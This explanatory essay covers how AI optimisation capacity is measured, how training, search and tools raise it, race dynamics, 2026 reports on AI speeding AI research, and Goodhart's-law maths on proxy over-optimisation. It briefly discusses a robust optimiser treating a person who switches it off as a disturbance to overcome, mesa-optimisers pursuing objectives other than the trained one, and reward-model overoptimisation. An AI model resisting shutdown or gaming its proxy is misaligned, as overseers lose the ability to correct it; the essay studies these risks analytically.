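# Preventing Strong Optimisation in AI, or Directing It Toward Safe Problem-Solving

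## What optimisation capacity is and what preventing it could mean

Optimisation means steering toward outcomes that rank highly on some objective. An engineer who reorganises a factory to make more nails for the same money is optimising, and so is a chess program that picks the moves most likely to win. In artificial intelligence, the word covers both how developers make systems and much of what the finished systems do. Optimisation capacity is the strength of this steering, meaning how improbable an outcome a system can reliably reach. An AI system with high optimisation capacity might find medicines that no human team would find, but it might also work just as effectively toward an objective that nobody meant to give it. By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly arguing for slowing the growth of this capacity or limiting it, while their critics said they should go much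 further.

### Measuring optimisation

The usual measure comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. Take the outcome that the system reached, count all the possible outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the number of possible outcomes altogether. That gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. A logarithm turns the chance into bits:

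optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the result scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. That share is about one in a thousand at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20.

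Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Optimization* (2008), applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would make a vehicle, so even an ordinary car reflects an enormous amount of optimisation. Faster and safer cars are still possible, so a system can have great optimisation capacity without finding the best outcome.

The number is meaningful only relative to a ranking and a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several proposed measures, replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then mean that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. Someone still has to choose the default, and one reader of the essay objected that working out the right one is most of the problem. The reader's example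 was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same lunch scores few bits in one place and many in the other. The ranking is also a problem, because a person who wants only to watch television at home reaches the top of their own ranking every evening, but people wouldn't call them powerful.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 essay describes two ways of adding utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) to the measure but adopts neither. Under one of them, doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits, although nothing about the system or the world has changed.

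Improbability is also not quite the same as difficulty. In the discussion beneath *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader proposed the task of writing ten million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either string. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so a song scores fewer bits, but composing one takes much more skill. Yudkowsky replied that the digits look easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program. Someone who could only feed random strings to a black-box checker would find the task harder than the song.

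Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. Because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway, the AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure it is gone. For anyone worried about safety, this is probably the most important limitation, because an AI can score low and still cause enormous side effects. The AI's vast effort on such an easy target is also a reason to distinguish capacity from optimisation pressure, which is how hard a particular process selects for a high score on a particular objective.

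Yudkowsky accepts that for most real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure, and he treats the measure as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate. So a regulator could not write a legal limit in bits and would have to use a stand-in, such as test scores or the amount of computation that went into a system.

### Optimisation as resistance to disturbance

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at behaviour over time, whereas Yudkowsky looks at the end result. Flint's "optimising system" moves toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states (the "basin of attraction"), and continues to do so when disturbed along the way.

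His simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess, say 1, and measures the error with the formula (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is right. The slope of the formula at the current guess shows which way to move, and the program takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of one thousandth, the first step takes the guess from 1 to 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through with, for instance, 1.7, the next steps move it back toward the root, and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a value like this while it was running.

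A team of builders with a blueprint behaves in a similar way. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls do not correct for disturbances, so nudging one while the others are moving changes where they come to rest.

Flint's account also allows for degrees of optimisation. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting points, but a fence will stop it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the fence. Adding the robot leaves the target unchanged but makes the system robust to many more kinds of interference. This matters for prevention because, in Flint's terms, a person trying to correct a system or switch it off is another disturbance, so the robustness that makes a machine useful on a building site could also make it hard to stop.

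### Three places where optimisation happens

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets these values. A computer measures the network's error on a task, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes the changes and repeats. This is gradient descent, the same method as in the square-root program, but with billions of numbers instead of one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system tries actions, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely in future. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

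Training is therefore one place where optimisation occurs, and what it searches through is possible settings of the network.

The trained model may also optimise while it runs, with its parameters fixed. A chess system can compare lines of play before it moves, and a language model can draft a plan, find a flaw and revise it before giving an answer. Not every model does this. Flint gives the example of a network that identifies faces in a single pass from image to label. This network is an AI system but not an optimising system, although its training was a process of optimisation.

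The third place is the software around the model, which collects many attempts, tests them, keeps the good ones and tries again. If a model's answers are spread evenly within the best thousandth of what random guessing would produce, a single answer is worth about 10 bits or a little more. A program that collects a thousand answers, scores them all and keeps the best will typically reach about the best millionth, or about 20 bits. The program has then added about 10 bits without changing the model. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds roughly one more bit, provided that the attempts really differ and the scoring distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

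A rule that limits training runs would leave this last route open, because someone with an existing model, a reliable test and plenty of computers could keep reaching less and less probable outcomes without training anything new.

### Capacity, goals and agency

Yudkowsky stresses that powerful optimisation processes need not rank outcomes the same way, and that some would steer toward results people consider bad. Flint adds the notion of retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to a system can give it a different target while it remains an optimising system. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot put a vase in another room. No similar change can redirect a ball rolling into a valley, and making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells. Hopes of directing strong AI toward useful work depend on it being retargetable, as the robot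 is.

Developers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they train on a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the real one, such as people's ratings of answers. A measure tends to become less reliable once people or machines optimise for it (Goodhart's law), and greater optimisation capacity does not fix a poor proxy.

Capacity is also separate from agency. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal. Flint's tree is an optimising system because it keeps growing toward its mature form after someone cuts off a branch, but it is not an agent. Flint relates his account to the work of the researcher Eric Drexler, who distinguishes AI services that do particular tasks from agents with goals of their own. A commenter on the 2023 essay suggested that gradient descent requires only a direction of improvement, while an agent has to choose between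 gambles. One gamble might offer a 70% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of a poor one, and another a 60% chance of an excellent result and a 40% chance of a terrible one. To choose between them, the agent needs some sense of how much better each result is, as well as how the results rank. Other commenters disputed this distinction, and one asked whether gradient descent might itself count as an agent acting on the parameters.

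What an agent can achieve depends on its access to resources as well as its intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that a fool who learns the password to a huge forgotten bank account can reach outcomes that Einstein could not. Conversely, a brilliant machine with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to steers nothing outside itself. Yudkowsky addresses the general point by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation, meaning optimisation power divided by the resources used. People can therefore reduce what an AI system can bring about by taking away its tools, money or contacts, even if the model stays as capable as before.

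### What "prevented" could mean

In the strictest sense, prevention means that nobody ever builds AI above some level of capacity. The level usually discussed is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) comes close to this position in one sentence, which says the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. That refusal is conditional, and the same post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

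A weaker aim is to delay the capacity and use the time to prepare for it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's newest model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other people who favour delay have years in mind, so supporting delay does not by itself commit someone to a long one.

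A cap sets a level that systems may not pass. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and the main test at the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI proposes perplexity as the main measure of capability. It reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among eight options. Perplexity describes only the trained model, not the loop of attempts and tests around it, so a cap that relied on it alone would miss part of a system's capacity. OpenAI does want other evaluations alongside it. A limit that rises whenever developers meet its conditions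 may also amount to a delay over a decade.

Confinement means allowing strong optimisation in some forms and uses but not in others. A government might allow a powerful system that searches for proofs and forbid one that runs a company unsupervised, or a developer might keep a model inside the laboratory. Amodei's proposal to block "the training or deployment" of models that cross thresholds without matching safeguards covers two different policies. Blocking training prevents the capacity from being created, while blocking only deployment leaves the model in existence, so much depends on who can use or steal it.

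The alternative to all four is to assume that the capacity will exist and focus on directing it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) tends towards this approach. He writes that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and societies, so how AI is built matters as well as whether it is built, and the how matters more when many organisations can build it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His own six-week delay shows that directing and delaying can be combined.

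In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that this gets the order wrong. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. The two disagree largely about how much time is needed. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI pursue what people intend, and he expects that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right about the years, the United States could not delay long enough on its own without losing that lead.

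## How AI development produces strong optimisation

How long a slowdown would have to last depends partly on what makes AI systems more capable and how quickly they improve. Developers train larger models, reward them for results, let them search for longer before answering, and connect them to tools. Competition pushes companies to do this quickly, and AI systems now do a growing share of the development work.

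### Larger training runs

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Much of this text records people solving problems. A model that can work out part of a solution is better at predicting the next line of a proof or program, so training on prediction alone builds some skill at mathematics and coding.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how prediction improves with scale. They fitted this formula:

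average prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is error that no model of this kind could remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling both N and D takes four times the compute. Doubling both shrinks the second term by about 21% and the third by about 18%. The returns diminish, but predictably, which helps a company justify a bigger training run. Better methods and data can also get the same result with less compute. The formula doesn't show which new abilities a given fall in error will bring.

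### Rewarding results

A model that only predicts text learns to imitate people, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs only a way to score results, so the model can learn without a human answer to copy. Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a mathematics problem and a program finds that four are correct. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the above-average answers more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If only one answer had been correct, training would have reinforced it more strongly, so rare successes have a large influence. If all sixteen had been wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

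In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had only learned to predict text. Its average score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model also began to write much longer answers and to go back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, with enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. In those experiments, training had mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This still increases optimisation capacity, which concerns what a system can reliably achieve. Epoch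 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that several measures of capability began to climb faster around the release of the first "reasoning" models in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Search, tools and memory

A model can also use more computation after training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and each extra token gives them another pass through the network to compare options or catch an error. Collecting many attempts and keeping the best can make a rare success likely. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 give more than 99%. Where no checker can pick out the successes, the software can choose the most common answer. When DeepSeek's model answered each competition problem 64 times, this method raised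 its score to 86.7%.

Developers can feed the results of a search back into training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, looked ahead from each position and usually found a better move than its network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to guess that move straight away, so the next search started from a stronger network and found even better moves.

Tools let a model take actions as well as give answers. In a typical agent, the model receives a goal and writes a command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or time runs out. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the agent also keeps notes in files, which let it resume a long task or pass work to another copy of the model.

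Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from errors, will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in the model, or a better way of noticing mistakes, can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually finishes.

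### Whether training creates a searcher

In all of these cases, people set up the search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) suggested that training could also produce a model that runs its own search. The paper called this a "mesa-optimiser", meaning a model that internally searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents.

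A network that plays chess can't store the right move for every position, because there are far more positions than parameters. A compact procedure for looking ahead would take less space and would also work in unfamiliar positions. Gradient descent favours whatever performs well, so it might produce such a procedure, especially when tasks are varied and the network has enough computation for each decision. But gradient descent adjusts a model according to its outputs, so the model's internal objective could differ from the one it was trained on.

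Later experiments have supported parts of this account. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero's network with its external search turned off. They could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity in selected positions, and interfering with that activity damaged its play. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes internally before it began a line of verse. When they suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme.

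Other networks use less orderly methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models did arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb, each covering some range of numbers, rather than a general procedure. The chess and poetry experiments show planning, but none of them found an explicit objective that a model pursues across many kinds of task, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most for safety. Much of the search has appeared in the text that reasoning models write before they answer, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues did not emphasise. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that rewarding outcomes produces models that search for solutions, but much weaker evidence that these models have fixed goals of their own.

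### Why tools tend to become agents

One response is to build only tools, which give advice and leave people to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed this in 2012, using the example of an online map that suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that such tools would lose to agents for two reasons.

The simpler reason is economic. If a system can make a decision in a second and a person takes an hour to approve it, the person becomes the bottleneck. A trading firm that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't, and as the system improves, the person's review adds less and less.

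Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better. Building an intelligent system involves many choices, such as which examples to study, which experiment to run next, when to look something up and how long to think. A developer can fix these choices in advance, or let the system make them and reward it when they turn out well. Branwen cited research in which the second approach did better. For instance, a system that chooses its own training examples can concentrate on the ones it finds confusing. So even a developer who wants only a very good tool has a reason to build an agent into it.

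Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the strongest reply to Branwen. Choosing the next training example is an action in the technical sense, but it has a narrow purpose and soon ends. It doesn't require a lasting goal in the outside world, so developers could get the benefits of learned choices within AI services that do bounded tasks. This answers Branwen's point about learning better than his economic one, because a company still saves time and wages by removing the person who approves each action.

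Experience at Anthropic partly supports each side. Staff told the evaluation organisation METR that most of the speed-up in their research came from AI assistance, and less from fully autonomous work. But according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the share of research that Claude led under human supervision rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. So far, people still make the final decisions while delegating more and more of the work.

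### Racing and safety

Competition can also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

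If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each does best by choosing

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and with μ and e both equal to 1, s is one half and so is the chance of disaster. With ten teams, s falls to one tenth and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, but they don't reduce by as much the chance that a small cut in safety will put the team in first place. Greater enmity, e, also raises the risk. If the two teams halve e, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

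Disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then take precautions only up to its lead over the second team, divided by e. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with one half when nobody knows any team's capability. If the lead is only 0.05, the chance is 95%. This complicates verification, because checking that rivals comply with an agreement may also reveal how close they are.

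The model leaves out a lot, since it allows only one winner and its teams can't negotiate, share safety research or profit from a reputation for care. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has shown it's possible to "build carefully and succeed commercially". The article also reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Commitments of this size give the company a strong reason not to fall behind, whatever its chief executive thinks of the pace of development.

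### Where capacity stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds on software tasks. This rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the models ran, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

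METR updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but judgement lagged. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

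Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the time horizons mislead people about ordinary work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than those in tests a program can mark. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested. The gap is plausible because reinforcement learning is most effective on work with a clear finish, which is also the only kind of work for which developers can build automatic tests.

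Mathematical tasks have the clearest end point. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

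Mathematicians have yet to absorb the ideas. Alpöge published only the code and a four-page note, not a conventional paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, then at least two more years and general acceptance. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

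The proof is strong evidence that AI can help reach extremely improbable outcomes when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. It doesn't show how often AI succeeds, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other problems Claude attempted or how much computing it used. It is also hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of an expert who worked with it for months. Most of business, politics and medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker.

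### AI systems speeding up AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, gains in its capacity could speed up further gains. Claude already writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. In an analysis of Anthropic's code output, Kwa considers the case where the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half the researcher's time and can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double output.

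Staff impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models appear to speed programmers up, but that the trial method has become unreliable.

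The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

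The main published evidence that AI progress is accelerating is an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly as much progress as two years had before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

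Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in September. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's estimate at the time, in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, was at least 1.5 times. This is closer to METR's finding than it sounds, because Anthropic gave a minimum, which matches the bottom of METR's interval, while METR gave a best guess. Anthropic's report on another model, Haiku 5.5, put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it also counted models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also saw computing records, staffing data and interviews, so it did not have to rely only on the slope of one line.

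A sustained acceleration is hard to establish from a single year, because a year contains few models and one exceptional model can steepen the whole trend line. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to METR's result. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and after allowing for a one-off jump, he estimated the acceleration at about 1.4 times. METR got the same figure when it included models from every developer. That could mean that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

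METR says that other evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the strongest part of the case. Some speed-up looks likely, but the case for a doubling rests largely on trusting METR's judgement.

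The exact number matters because Anthropic plans stronger security and closer monitoring at a threshold of two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez says that Anthropic has since acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it crossed the threshold.

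A doubling is some way from full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. Anthropic wrote earlier in 2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing what to pursue. The useless AI-designed evaluations in METR's November tests suggest the same weakness. METR nevertheless saw no clear shortage of computing, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. If better models lead to successors sooner, developers will have less time to test each model before it helps build the next, which is why some proposals would impose waiting periods.

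## Why strong optimisation of an imperfect goal goes wrong

A flaw in a proxy that hardly matters in a weak system can matter a great deal in a strong one. Goodhart's law, in its usual form, doesn't specify when the problem starts or how bad it gets. Since 2024 several papers have tried to answer both questions mathematically.

### A proxy as the goal plus an error

Suppose a developer scores a large number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

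proxy score = true value + error

In the simplest case, the true value and the error are independent of each other, average zero and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. An answer with a proxy score of m then has an expected true value of

m × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

Variance measures spread. If the two parts have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 has, on average, a true value of 2 and an error of 2. If each part has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 answers will typically score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. The best of a million will score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. The gap between score and true value grows with the number of answers, but the true value rises too, so picking the top answer still helps.

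Errors often aren't independent, though. People who rate medical answers might prefer reassuring ones, so that answers which leave out bad news get the most flattering errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normal distributions that allows for this. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For high scores,

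expected true value ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy score comes with a quarter-point drop in true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the true value varies more than the error. A developer would probably notice a proxy this bad anyway, because it would tend to give worse answers higher scores even in an ordinary sample. A proxy that works well on ordinary answers and fails only on extreme ones is much harder to catch.

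### Errors with heavy tails

How a proxy behaves at the extremes depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same factor, so enormous errors are uncommon but still occur.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses answers whose true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the error follows a power law. The table shows one such case, in which doubling the error divides its probability by about 5.7.

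| Score required | How much likelier a perfect answer is to pass than a worthless one | Average true value of the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 400 times | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5.7 times | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.03 times | 0.50 |

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, a worthless one is worth 0, and the score is the true value plus an error. A perfect answer then needs an error of only 0.1 to score 1.1, while a worthless one needs 1.1. To score 100, they need errors of 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely, so a score that high is very little evidence of quality. The average true value of answers that pass is then about the same as if the developer had picked answers at random.

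The result depends on how the true value and the error are distributed. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner than a power law's, the average true value rises and then levels off. If the true value and the error both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top scorers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions for independent errors. The gain disappears in the limit when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, but the expected true value grows indefinitely when the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound.

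The worst case occurs when the proxy's error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is lower. Selecting harder on the proxy then makes outcomes worse, without limit. Checking the error's average and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

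Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe two main regimes. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the top scorers, and further optimisation is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation lowers the expected true value. They suggest that the regime depends mainly on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's.

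In the original theorems, the correlation also falls to zero with normal distributions, because the top scores are close together and the differences between them are mostly noise. But the expected true value keeps rising, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". A negative correlation doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off than at the start either, since the average in the table only returns to its starting value of 0.5.

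A heavier error tail can sometimes do less harm. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. The true value averages 1 before selection. Among answers that score at least 100, it averages about one ten-thousandth with a fairly heavy error tail and about one hundred-millionth with a lighter one, because a lighter tail produces a huge error only when the true value is almost zero. Which answers have large errors can therefore matter as much as how common those errors are.

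### Evidence from experiments

In the best-known early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold standard" scoring function to stand in for what people want. They trained proxy models to predict its scores, then optimised a language model to score well on the proxies. As optimisation continued, the language model's gold-standard score rose and then fell. The fall was gentler when the proxy was larger or had more training data. This suggests that better proxies help, although an artificial standard can't reveal mistakes that real human judges would make.

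Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They knew the true reward in each world and trained agents on proxies that matched it to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on which proxies they tried, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

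Their geometric explanation represents all the ways an agent could behave as a solid shape with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward as arrows pointing in slightly different directions. At first, moving along the proxy's arrow also increases the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches a side of the shape, where it can't do more of one thing without doing less of another, and has to move along that side. The direction that still raises the proxy may now reduce the true reward, and this can happen again at each new side the agent reaches.

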